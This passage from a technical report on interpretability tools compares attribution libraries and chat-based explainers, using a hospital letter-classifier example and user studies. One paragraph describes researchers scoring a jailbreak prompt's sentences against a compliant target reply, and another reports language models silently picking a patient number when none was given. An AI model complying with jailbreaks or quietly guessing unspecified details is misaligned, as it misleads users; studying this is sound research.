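In a separate study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations of a prediction about reoffending. They often chose an explainer because of the theory behind it, its publication date, or because its output matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two used a measure such as faithfulness.

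Intuition is a particularly bad guide for finding errors. If the clinic model relies on a letterhead, the correct explanation will highlight the letterhead, and a physician may prefer one that highlights symptoms. People can also seem to benefit from explanations that contain no information. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers which of two models of rental prices would be more accurate. On one version of the data, workers who saw SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time, and those who saw random scores were right 60.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the second group simply picked the model with the lower displayed error. The engineer could run a similar test by shuffling the scores on some letters without telling the physician which ones. If the physician finds those explanations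 just as convincing, she can't judge an explanation by how sensible it looks.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree, to a degree the developer can adjust. This could spare users some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't settle a dispute about the one the hospital already uses.

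Sarpong and Commey argue that many disagreements between explainers are not real conflicts, because the methods measure different things. Even on a three-word note, LIME, occlusion and Shapley values can all be correct and still differ. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or tokens, then comparing their baselines and ways of removing words, and finally running each with more samples. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. For the physician, making a natural edit to the disputed word will usually be quicker and will answer her actual question.

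### An order of checks

A reviewer of the physician's analysis could work through the following list. It starts with quick checks of a single explanation, because an explanation that fails them isn't worth days of further testing.

1. The notes name the letter, the class, the explainer and its settings, and a colleague can reproduce the scores.
2. The top words stay the same with new random seeds. If the explainer is LIME, its linear model also comes close to the clinic model's output for the full letter.
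3. The ranking beats a random order on both deletion and insertion.
4. The explainer finds a planted shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the model. The engineer has to do this only once for each type of model and shortcut.
5. A natural edit changes the prediction in the direction that the physician wrote down beforehand, and a control edit does not.
6. The same edit works on other missed letters, and then on letters from the 1,000 that the engineer set aside.
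7. The conclusion goes no further than the edits. "Replacing 'follow-up' raised the probability in 15 of 18 letters" would pass, but "the model ignores symptoms" would not.

An explanation that fails the third or fourth check may still point to a word worth editing, but the edits are then the only evidence for that word. If no word passes the fifth check, the reviewer can still accept the analysis as complete, with the conclusion that no single word explains these errors. The physician could then test phrases or whole sentences, or ask the engineer to train the model on more letters like the ones it missed.

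## Applying the tools to models that generate text

Suppose the hospital replaced its classifier with a language model that reads each letter and writes a short recommendation for the booking clerk. The clerk would get reasons as well as a decision. But a written recommendation doesn't provide the fixed list of classes that the confusion matrix needs or a number for LIME to explain.

### Turning answers back into classes

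Building a confusion matrix requires first sorting the answers into urgent and routine. A rule that searches for the word "urgent" would also label "this does not need an urgent appointment" as urgent. People read more carefully but more slowly, and two clinicians may disagree about "see within the next few weeks". Another language model could sort 1,000 answers in minutes, but its mistakes would look like mistakes by the model under test.

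Small sorting errors distort the confusion matrix most when one class is rare. Suppose the new model performs the same as the old classifier, recommending an urgent appointment for 60 of the 100 urgent letters and 30 of the 900 routine ones. If the sorter misreads 5% of the answers at random, the matrix will show about 59 urgent letters caught and 72 false alarms (30 × 0.95 + 870 × 0.05). Recall hardly changes, but precision falls from 67% to 45%. The physician can check the sorter by classifying a random sample of answers herself. The sorter could also put unclear answers, such as "phone the patient first", in a third category instead of labeling them urgent or routine.

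LIT's own scores for generated text don't solve the problem. Google's tutorial *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* lists BLEU and ROUGE as the available metrics. Both count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so an answer can score well even if it contradicts the reference. For example, "This letter is urgent" and "This letter is not urgent" share nearly all their words.

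If the engineer can get the model's probabilities, he can avoid sorting by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, "Urgent" and "Routine". PAIR's LIT has a scoring mode for predefined answers, and a wrapper could also return the two numbers as class probabilities, so that the confusion matrix and LIME would work as before. But this changes the task, because a model that normally writes three sentences of reasoning before its recommendation may give a different one when it has to answer immediately.

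### A table of scores for every answer

A text generator makes a new prediction for each token it writes. The probability of an answer with n tokens, given the prompt x, is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model predicts each token of its answer separately, and each prediction has its own attributions. For a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer, that makes 500 × 200 = 100,000 scores. Earlier answer tokens also influence later ones, which adds another 19,900 scores. A table of that size is too large to read, and most of its cells are of no interest, such as the influence of a date in the prompt on a comma in the answer.

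The user therefore has to choose which part of the answer to explain, called the target span, and the unit of text that receives each score. If the physician selects only the words "routine appointment" and scores the 25-sentence prompt by sentence, she gets 25 scores for the prompt, plus a few for the earlier sentences of the answer.

The user may need to explain more than one target phrase. If the model wrote "the symptoms have resolved" just before "routine appointment", the attributions for "routine appointment" may put most of the weight on the earlier phrase. To find out what in the letter led to that phrase, the user has to make it the next target.

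The choice of unit can also change the result. LIT adds up the token scores in each segment, which favours long segments. A 40-token sentence with 0.01 per token gets 0.40, while a five-token sentence with 0.05 per token gets 0.25. Averaging would reverse the order. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents an IBM library in which one method can average the scores instead. If summing and averaging rank different sentences first, the physician should edit both sentences and check how the model's output changes.

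### Sequence salience in LIT

LIT's view for generated text is called sequence salience. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues designed it for people who write prompts, and describe it in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024).

1. The user enters a prompt, and LIT runs the model to get an answer. The user can also supply an answer.
2. The user chooses a unit: tokens, words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or a custom pattern.
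3. The user clicks part of the answer. LIT feeds the existing text back to the model and computes how sensitive the loss on the selected tokens is to each earlier token's embedding.
4. LIT colours the earlier segments, with darker colours for higher scores.
5. The user edits the prompt, LIT generates a new answer, and the user repeats the process.

The view offers two fast methods, gradient norm (the length of the gradient) and gradient times input. A developer can add slower ones such as LIME.

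A user can supply an answer that the model did not give, to see which parts of the prompt would favour it. Wei and colleagues use this to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. They take "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" as the target and score the sentences of a prompt about training recruits. The request for guidance on causing physical harm scored highest, at 0.19, only slightly above two harmless-looking sentences that scored 0.15 and 0.14.

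In the main demonstration, a developer prompts Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to predict whether a restaurant customer will like a dish. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer then asks whether someone who likes cheese but can't eat eggs will like Quiche Lorraine. Google provides a version of the demonstration that includes the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers at each stage.

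| Prompt | Analysis by the model | Recommendation by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A savoury tart with cheese and eggs" | "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." |
| One example corrected | "This dish contains eggs and cheese, which you don't like." | "Avoid." |
| Two principles added as well | "This dish contains eggs, which you can't eat." | "Not suitable for you." |

To explain the original recommendation, the developer selects it and groups the scores by sentence. One line in the worked examples, the analysis of an onion soup, turns dark. It correctly notes that the customer dislikes onions, but the next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake. When the developer changes that recommendation to "Avoid", the model's advice about the quiche changes too.

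The new analysis is still wrong. It says the customer dislikes eggs, but Google points out that the customer can't eat them. It also says the customer dislikes cheese, the one food listed as a favourite. The developer gets a correct answer after adding two principles to the top of the prompt, one asking for a brief analysis and the other for clear advice about dietary restrictions.

The view helped, but it highlighted the line next to the mistake. Proofreading the three examples would also have found the mistake, although the view would save more time in a prompt with fifty. The edit is better evidence than the colours, but it was tested on only one dish. A cheese board for the same customer would be a useful control, because a model that had merely become more negative would advise against that too. Gradient norm can't show that the model gave its final answer for the right reason, although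 Google takes the strong colour on the dietary principle as a sign that it did. The developer also added both principles at once, so deleting only the dietary one would be a simple test.

A second case from Tenney and colleagues shows that a map can improve even when the answer doesn't. The model got a school maths problem wrong, and the map spread its colour evenly over all the earlier answers in the prompt. The developer guessed that calculation notes in the prompt were interfering with the model's calculation and removed them. The map then highlighted the right numbers, but the model still got the wrong result.

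Sequence salience works without extra code on Gemma and the other open-weight text generators that LIT supports. Google's *Using LIT with Gemma* recommends a free cloud GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a paid one for the 7-billion version. LIT's model server limits the prompt and answer to a combined 512 tokens by default, so the engineer would have to raise the limit to run the 700-token example above.

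Version 1.3 of LIT also added a connection to Gemini, Google's closed model, according to the release notes on SourceForge. Users can generate answers with Gemini, edit prompts, compare models side by side and compute BLEU and ROUGE. But Google restricts sequence salience to models that users host themselves. The tutorial names Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Users enter the model's name as a setting, so newer versions may also work.

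### Interpreto, Inseq and Captum

Python users have more methods to choose from. Interpreto, by Poché and colleagues, includes ten attribution methods and the insertion and deletion tests. Four of the methods alter the input: LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Sobol. Sobol measures how much of the variation in the output each word accounts for when many words change at once. The other six methods use gradients. They include integrated gradients and several that repeat the gradient calculation on noisy copies of the input.

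For a text generator, the engineer passes in the prompt and the answer, then clicks an output token to see its attributions. In the developers' example with Qwen3-0.6B, the token "language" has the most influence on "models". The example demonstrates the display but reveals little about the model, since "language models" is a common phrase and the developers wrote the text themselves.

It is hard to say which attribution method suits text generators best. *Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a variant of the comprehensiveness measure. Occlusion scored higher than LIME on all six models, for example 4.24 against 2.21 on Llama 3 8B. *Noiser* also proposes one of the ten methods, and that method scored highest on every model. The Gemma results probably contain a copying error, because eight methods each have the same score, to four decimal places,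 for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions.

Interpreto can also look for concepts in four steps. Concepts are patterns in the model's internal numbers that may correspond to something a person would recognise.

1. **Split the model.** The engineer picks a layer, runs many texts through the model and records the layer's output for each token in a matrix A.
2. **Learn the concepts.** A program approximates A as C × D. Each row of D is one concept, and C records how strongly each token activates it. Interpreto has 15 options for this step, from PCA to sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that describe each token using only a few concepts out of a large set.
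3. **Label the concepts.** The engineer lists the words or texts that activate a concept most, or has a language model describe them.
4. **Score their importance.** Gradients measure how much each concept affects the output.

Poché and colleagues demonstrate the first three steps on Qwen3-0.6B with 100 news articles and 20 concepts, using GPT-4.1-nano to write the labels. The whole process took less than three minutes on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory, whereas large sparse autoencoders can take hours.

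The first ten labels include four that a physician could not tell apart: "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be vague and redundant, and that when a concept makes no sense, nobody can determine whether the problem lies in the model, the concept or the label. They left out the fourth step because they consider importance scores less informative about a text generator's overall behaviour. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that any of the concepts affected what the model wrote.

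Interpreto is one of several libraries for generated text.

| Library | What it explains | What it needs | How it treats an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Generated text | The weights | Scores each input token for each output token, and can explain why the model preferred one wording to another |
| Captum | Classifiers and generated text | Output probabilities, or the weights for gradient methods | Can explain the log probability of the whole answer |
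| SHAP | Classifiers and generated text | Outputs, in some cases only text | Gives separate scores for each output token |
| Interpreto | Classifiers and generated text | The weights | Shows the scores for one output token at a time |
| ICX360 | Generated text | Text, probabilities or weights, depending on the method | Explains a phrase, a sentence or more at once |

Published comparisons of these libraries usually come from the developers of one of them, so they need checking. Wei's group and Poché's group both list Captum as lacking control over the unit of explanation. Yet in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) used Captum to score sentences and phrases that they supplied themselves. Captum accepts such units, but users have to define them.

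Of these five libraries, Interpreto comes closest to a combined toolkit because it has attributions and sparse autoencoders in one package. It can't yet trace a concept back to the input words that activated it, but its developers plan to add this. None of the five finds circuits, which remain outside Interpreto's scope, but CircuitKIT (2026) does. Research is also extending attribution beyond words, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for attributing a model's outputs to its representations and weights.

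### When only text comes back

If the hospital rents a closed model, it may receive only the written answer. The physician could ask the model which sentences in the letter mattered. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) warn that this is circular, because the explanation comes from the same process it is supposed to check and may be plausible but false.

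LIME can still work if something turns each answer into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a function a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log probability of the original answer y given an altered prompt x′:

S = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When a model returns only text, perturbation methods generate a new answer from each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. If deleting a sentence from a letter in the prompt produces a very different recommendation, that sentence gets a high score.

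The choice of similarity measure matters because some measures can miss a contradiction between two answers. Cosine similarity between embeddings may miss one, since "book an urgent appointment" and "do not book an urgent appointment" may have similar embeddings. A natural language inference model, which checks whether one answer follows from the other, should detect the contradiction. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text. They divide a number among parts of the input, and here that number depends on which similarity measure the engineer picked.

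Sampling adds noise because most text generators choose each token partly at random, so the same letter can produce two different answers. Suppose answers to the unchanged letter have an average similarity of 0.85 to the original answer, and deleting a sentence lowers this to 0.80. The sentence's effect is 0.05 rather than 0.20, because sampling alone accounts for the other 0.15. If the similarity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the engineer needs about 31 answers to each version of the letter to measure the difference to within 0.05 either way. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but a small edit to the letter can still change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

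Explaining a generative model also takes more computation than explaining a classifier, because the model has to write a whole answer for every altered letter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the computation by starting with sentences as the units and using about ten altered copies per unit, with only a few units changed in each copy. A letter with 15 sentences would need 150 answers. If the physician then split the two highest-scoring sentences into 13 words each, the 13 remaining sentences and 26 words would make 39 units, which would need another 390 answers. The total would be 540 answers, compared with 2,000 for 200 separate words at the same rate.

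They tested this approach on summaries and on questions about a passage, using models with up to 20 billion parameters. In one example, it traced "motorway" in a summary to "M54" in the article, which a search for copied words would miss. They report that their explanations were more faithful than those from SHAP's standard method for text and Captum's LIME, which could make at least as many calls to the model. Some similarity measures gave nearly the same explanations as the log probability, so the approach may work nearly as well on these tasks without access to probabilities. In a separate test, people rated some explanations as differing in faithfulness even though they looked alike on the automatic measures, but this is weaker evidence because a plausible explanation can be wrong.

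Two other methods alter the prompt differently. CELL, a method in ICX360, searches for small changes to the prompt that produce an answer with a chosen property, such as contradicting the original answer. The physician would read an edited letter instead of a set of scores. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps left by LIME's deletions and reports more stable explanations than random deletion gives. It seems intended mainly for classifiers, so it would suit answers that the hospital has already sorted into urgent and routine.

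### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Calls to a closed model cost money, so some researchers use a second model to calculate the scores. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) query the closed model once and keep its answer. They then give altered prompts to a smaller open-weight model and measure the probability it assigns to that answer. Because the answer stays fixed, there is no sampling noise.

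The researchers compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier version of LIME that asks the closed model for a new answer for each altered prompt. The closed model was GPT-4o mini, the open one had 8 billion parameters, and both methods used 60 altered prompts per question. In each of 50 general-knowledge questions, the researchers had marked the five words they considered most influential. They measured AUROC, the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. RoPE-LIME reached 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, where guessing would give 0.50. RoPE-LIME is much cheaper than gSMILE and ranks words somewhat better, but its ranking is only slightly better than a random one.

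A second test used questions with supporting documents and treated each sentence as a unit. For two or three sentences, RoPE-LIME's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for removing one sentence at a time. For nine to eleven sentences, the figures were 0.62 and 0.50. These results probably overstate RoPE-LIME's performance, because Picov and Goru tried up to 18 settings for each length and reported the one that scored best on the same questions. In the group with the most sentences, which had only 24 questions, the best setting scored 0.82 and the next best 0.68.

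A more basic problem is that the scores describe the smaller open model rather than GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini relied on "follow-up" but the open model ignored it, RoPE-LIME would give the word a low score. Comparing the scores with words or sentences that people consider important can't reveal this error, because people don't know what GPT-4o mini relied on either.

Rezaee and colleagues instead train a stand-in on the closed model's own answers. One network learns to give a low score, called an energy, to prompts and answers that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen target sentence in the answer. It minimises

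E(selected sentences, target) − E(other sentences, target) + λ × (sum of the selection weights)

where E is the energy and the last term discourages it from selecting everything. After training, an explanation needs no calls to the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues report competitive quality in tests that treated open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B as closed.

They also acknowledge that the method is observational. It learns which sentences tend to go together, so a sentence about breathlessness in a letter will usually match one about breathlessness in the answer, whether or not it affected the recommendation. The training includes mismatched fragments to discourage such shortcuts. The hospital would also have to retrain the networks if the provider changed the model. For a few important letters, editing the sentence and asking for several new answers would be simpler and more direct.

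### What closed weights rule out

The available views depend on what the provider returns.

| What the hospital receives | What the physician can use |
|---|---|
| Text only | Edited letters, side-by-side comparison, a confusion matrix after sorting, and LIME based on similarity |
| Text and the probabilities needed to score fixed answers | The same views, plus LIME based on probabilities and direct comparison of fixed answers |
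| The weights | All of these, plus sequence salience, attention, head-importance rankings, projections of the model's own embeddings, and concepts |

Current closed-weight frontier models usually fall into the first row, and sometimes partly into the second. The physician can still map these models' answers using embeddings from a separate model.

Even the published demonstrations on open-weight models use small ones. Interpreto's gallery goes up to Llama 3.1 8B, and the sequence salience examples use Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model of known size in these demonstrations had 20 billion parameters, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues accessed it only through its text output. Larger open-weight models need far more memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and one with a trillion takes up 2,000 GB, not counting gradients.

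A larger model may also fail in different ways. One wrong example was enough to mislead the 2-billion-parameter Gemma about a quiche, but a much stronger model might have ignored the mistake. If the hospital tests prompts on a small open-weight model because the views work on it, the engineer should retest every useful prompt edit on the model that will process the letters.

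## Choosing which view to open, and what user studies show

The physician can now choose from about a dozen views, and she has to decide which one to open first. A machine-learning engineer makes this choice from experience, but a domain expert may open the wrong view, or open the right one and read it as the answer to a different question. Researchers have tried to help by letting users ask questions in plain language, and a few studies have compared this with a dashboard of panels.

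### How LIT guides the user

LIT hides views that don't fit the declared specs and keeps the same letters selected across the rest. It also groups views into tabs by workflow, so views that people tend to use together share a tab.

These features save the physician time once she knows what she wants to see, but they don't help her choose a view for a particular question. Suppose she wonders whether the model ignores symptoms near the end of a letter. The salience maps, the attention view and the Datapoint Editor all look relevant. The Datapoint Editor is the best choice because she can test the idea directly by editing the letter, but nothing on the page indicates this.

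Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, argue that LIT and similar dashboards can't handle arbitrary follow-up questions and require a lot of expertise, because users must already know which explanation to run. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, make the same point about clinicians, who have to work out which view matches a clinical question. They add that people without this knowledge often look passively at whatever is on the screen.

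Tenney and colleagues built LIT for practitioners who experiment with many methods. These users want to choose their own views, and a tool that chose for them could get in their way. Leaving the choice to users is therefore defensible, but it doesn't help the physician.

A practitioner may have to change views to find a fault. Poché and colleagues give the example of a user investigating an emotion classifier with their library, Interpreto. The user starts with attributions, switches to concepts, and finds that the label index is mismatched, so the model's outputs are attached to the wrong emotion names. The example is an illustration, not a study, so it doesn't show that real users would make the switch. A confusion matrix would probably have exposed the fault sooner, as it does with other label swaps.

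In many workplaces, colleagues provide the guidance. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpreting a model often involves people in different roles comparing their ideas of how it works. At the hospital, the physician could describe her question to the engineer, who would pick the view. This may well be the best arrangement while he has time.

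### Turning a question into operations

Slack and colleagues' TalkToModel replaces the panels with a chat window. It works with classifiers for tabular data, meaning rows of numbers and categories such as a patient's age and blood glucose. It answers a question in three steps.

1. A language model translates the question into a small programming language with about two dozen operations. These include filtering the data, changing a value, making predictions, listing errors and explaining a prediction.
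2. The system runs the operations on the data and the classifier.
3. It inserts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model can't invent a number.

In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel filters the patients by age, runs the model, then raises their BMI by 10 and runs it again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. When the user then asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group", the system applies the same filter. This resembles LIT's shared selection, except that the user describes the group in words.

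Slack and colleagues checked the language against a published list of 31 typical questions about AI systems and found that it could express 30 of them. Translating questions correctly is harder. Their best translator produced exactly the right operations for 64% to 77% of the reworded questions in three test sets. The figure fell to between 24% and 51% when a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples.

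A translation error can be hard to notice. If the system drops an age filter, it still returns a plausible percentage, but for the wrong patients. TalkToModel repeats the filter in its reply, for example "on data with age greater than 30", so a careful user can check it.

### Choosing an explainer by its score

When a user asks why the model made a prediction, TalkToModel also chooses the explainer. It runs KernelSHAP and LIME with four kernel widths (0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.0), then shows the explanation that scores best on a faithfulness test. The user can override this by asking for a particular method.

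The test adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Slack and colleagues call the result the fudge score:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the predicted probability for the original example and εₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each feature. The mask m contains a 1 for each feature that gets noise and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The system uses N = 10,000 noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a categorical feature, it instead replaces the value 30% of the time with one drawn at random from the dataset.

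It then adds up the scores for the top feature, the top two features, and so on:

Faith = Σₖ Fudge(f, x, top k features), for k = 1 to K

where K is half the number of features, rounded down. If two explanations score within 0.01 of each other, the system picks the one whose ranking is more stable under small changes to the input.

Suppose a model has four features, so K is 2. One explanation ranks glucose first and BMI second. Noise in glucose alone changes the prediction by 0.06 on average, and noise in both features changes it by 0.08, for a total of 0.14. A second explanation ranks age first and glucose second, and the corresponding changes are 0.01 and 0.065, for a total of 0.075. The system shows the first explanation because its total is larger.

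This spares the user a choice that few domain experts could make, but the test has gaps. It ignores signs, so an explanation that picked the right features but reversed every sign would score just as well. It also tests only small changes, and a decision-tree model's output may not change until a value crosses a threshold. Finally, it compares only five attributions, so the score can't show whether the user would have learned more from a confusion matrix or an edited example.

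The method would also be hard to apply to the clinic letters, and slow. Small amounts of numerical noise can't be added to words, so the engineer would have to delete or replace words, which brings back the problem of unnatural texts. For a letter of 200 words, K is 100, and testing five explanations with 10,000 copies at each step would take up to 5 million runs. At 500 runs a second, that is almost three hours for one letter. Using far fewer copies would be faster but would make the scores noisier.

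### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists, and with 13 people who had at least graduate-level training in machine learning. Only two of the healthcare workers had experience with machine learning beyond reading about it.

Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with Explainer Dashboard, a popular open-source tool. The researchers provided tutorials for both and randomised the order. One question asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could also answer "could not determine", which counted as not completing the question.

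| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine-learning group, dashboard | Machine-learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on completed questions | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row multiplies the first two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

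Two questions about the most important features for a single prediction accounted for 47.4% of the healthcare workers' dashboard errors and 44.4% of the machine-learning group's. To answer them, participants had to open the feature importance tab, select the explanation for the right patient, and rank the features. These questions don't explain the whole accuracy gap between the dashboard and TalkToModel. The percentages imply that the healthcare workers made 57 mistakes on the dashboard, 27 of them on these questions. Without those 27 mistakes, their accuracy would have been 82%, still below TalkToModel's 91.8%.

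The machine-learning group did no better with the dashboard than the healthcare workers did. People with graduate training should know the difference between an explanation of one prediction and a summary of the whole model, so this result weakens the claim that dashboards are hard because users don't know which explanation to run. The group was small, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding and operating the right panel.

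The study also gave participants the questions to answer. Someone who needs to know whether glucose matters more than age for patient 49 can type almost exactly that into a chat window. The physician starts with a vaguer problem, such as why the model misses urgent letters, and has to break it down into questions herself. TalkToModel made answers much easier to find, but the study didn't test whether it helps people decide what to ask.

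Most healthcare workers (73%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 7 of the 13 people (54%) in the machine-learning group. One of the 13 explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself", which is consistent with the case for LIT as a tool for practitioners.

### Letting a language model call the tools

Newer systems use a general-purpose language model to choose the tool. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that needs no special training for each dataset. The language model receives the user's question, the earlier conversation, and a list of 20 functions with descriptions. It returns the functions to run, with details such as the patient's number, and a sentence describing what it will do. A server then runs the functions.

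Krjutškov and colleagues tested the assistant with three energy specialists, using a model that forecasts a building's electricity consumption. Each specialist answered five questions on each interface. Together they got 14 of 15 right (93%) with Explainer Dashboard and all 15 (100%) with the assistant, and all three preferred the assistant. They appear to have used the dashboard first, so they may have had more practice by the time they used the assistant.

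Barbu and colleagues adapted the assistant for a model that predicts heart disease. In their version, the server shows results to the user through fixed templates and never sends them to the language model, so patient records and explanations don't reach the company that runs the language model. However, any patient details that a physician types into a question still go to that company.

The design also limits the assistant's guidance. The component that suggests follow-up questions doesn't receive the results either, so unlike an experienced colleague, it can't base its suggestions on what the last view showed. For example, it can propose a counterfactual because the user has just asked about feature importance, but not because the top feature looks suspicious.

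Barbu and colleagues tested how well six language models choose among the 20 functions, using 343 conversational turns. A model succeeded on a turn if it got both the functions and their details right, or correctly called none. The best model, a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, succeeded on 90% of the turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers used in their user study, succeeded on 87% of all turns and 94% of simple direct requests. But when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, it succeeded in only 2 of 15 cases, because it usually ran a function instead of asking what the user meant.

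GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes made the worse mistake of picking patient 0 or patient 1, without saying so, when the user hadn't specified a patient. The assistant lists the functions it runs, so an attentive user could spot the wrong patient number, but a physician reading a plausible explanation may not look.

These tests mostly cover requests that match a function on the list. They don't show whether a language model would choose a sensible first step for the physician's broader question about missed letters. Krjutškov and colleagues also mention MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a network's internals. It comes closer to choosing a line of investigation, but it is meant for researchers.

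### Clinicians and students try both interfaces

Barbu and colleagues then compared the assistant with Explainer Dashboard. Both offered the same heart disease model, a decision tree, and the same kinds of explanation. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of dishonest AI use or other misconduct. The remaining five included students and a radiotherapist. Each answered six questions on each interface, and the order varied between participants.

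The clearest difference came from a question about which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five gave the correct answer, resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, all five named thalassemia status, the most important feature for the model as a whole. Barbu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the dashboard's layout, which put the explanation for one patient next to the ranking for all patients.

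That explanation fits the apparent errors in TalkToModel's study, but some of those answers may have been right. The two interfaces asked about different patients, and the paper doesn't say which feature mattered most for the dashboard patient, so it could also have been thalassemia status. One participant wrote "thal = 3.0", which gives a patient's value and so probably came from the chart for one patient. Even so, two of the five said they were unsure which information to use.

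The assistant also led one participant to confuse the chat model with the predictive model. When asked to describe the predictive model, the participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that ran the chat. Someone who confuses the two might trust a weak classifier because the chat is fluent, or blame the classifier for a mistake in the conversation. A hospital that used a chat model to explain its letter classifier would need to keep both models' names on the screen.

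Participants rated the assistant easier to use and clearer, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. Trust and likelihood of future use did not differ at the median. The most clinically experienced participant rated the two interfaces equally on every question.

All three interviewed participants wanted the two interfaces combined. One suggested putting the chat inside the dashboard, and another wanted dashboard charts inside the chat. This agrees with comments from the energy specialists, who sometimes found the dashboard's overview useful. But people may ask for both simply because asking takes no effort, and no one has yet tested whether a combined tool would be better or just more crowded.

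Some problems had little to do with either interface, and a better choice of view wouldn't have fixed them. One participant pointed out that general practitioners in Estonia don't have access to one of the model's inputs and measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

### Dialogue about language models

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies TalkToModel's approach to text. It was built for small transformer classifiers, including one that detects offensive tweets, so it is closer to the clinic model than the systems above. Users can ask for important words, counterfactuals, similar examples, a summary of the model's mistakes, or a rationale (an explanation in ordinary sentences).

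Ten students of computational linguistics and computer science tried it and rated each kind of response. For helpfulness, 69% of ratings were positive for summaries of mistakes and 63% for rationales, but only 42% for feature importance and 27% for counterfactuals. The counterfactual generator often failed to find an edit that changed the prediction, so the low rating may reflect problems with the generator more than the usefulness of counterfactuals in general.

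In a second test, six people tried to guess what a model had predicted for a text. They received explanations one at a time, in random order, and could guess whenever they felt ready. Afterwards they marked which explanations had helped.

| Explanation | Correct guesses when people used it | Share of ratings that called it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 95% | 68% |
| Important words | 91% | 83% |
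| Important sentences | 90% | 60% |
| Similar examples | 88% | 62% |
| Counterfactual | 85% | 25% |
| Adversarial example | 84% | 56% |

People used nearly four explanations per guess on average, and Feldhus and colleagues found that one was rarely enough. They suggest using rationales and important words to form an idea about the model, then counterfactuals and adversarial examples to check it. That order makes sense for the physician too, although the experiment didn't compare orders.

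The test is weak evidence that the explanations helped. Four of the six participants co-wrote the paper, and no one guessed without explanations. Many people could guess the label of an abusive tweet just by reading it. The percentages also overlap, because one correct guess counted for every explanation the person had used.

Another problem with the result for rationales is that in InterroLang, a separate language model writes them after receiving both the text and the classifier's prediction. A rationale that justifies the label "offensive" will usually reveal the label, even if it has nothing to do with how the classifier works. The physician might find such rationales the easiest explanation to read, but they would give her the least information about why the model missed a letter.

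*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses a single text-generating model to interpret the user's question, perform the task under examination, and explain its own answers. The system also offers similar examples, edited inputs, and attributions from Inseq, including LIME and integrated gradients. It can adapt its tutorials to beginners or experts.

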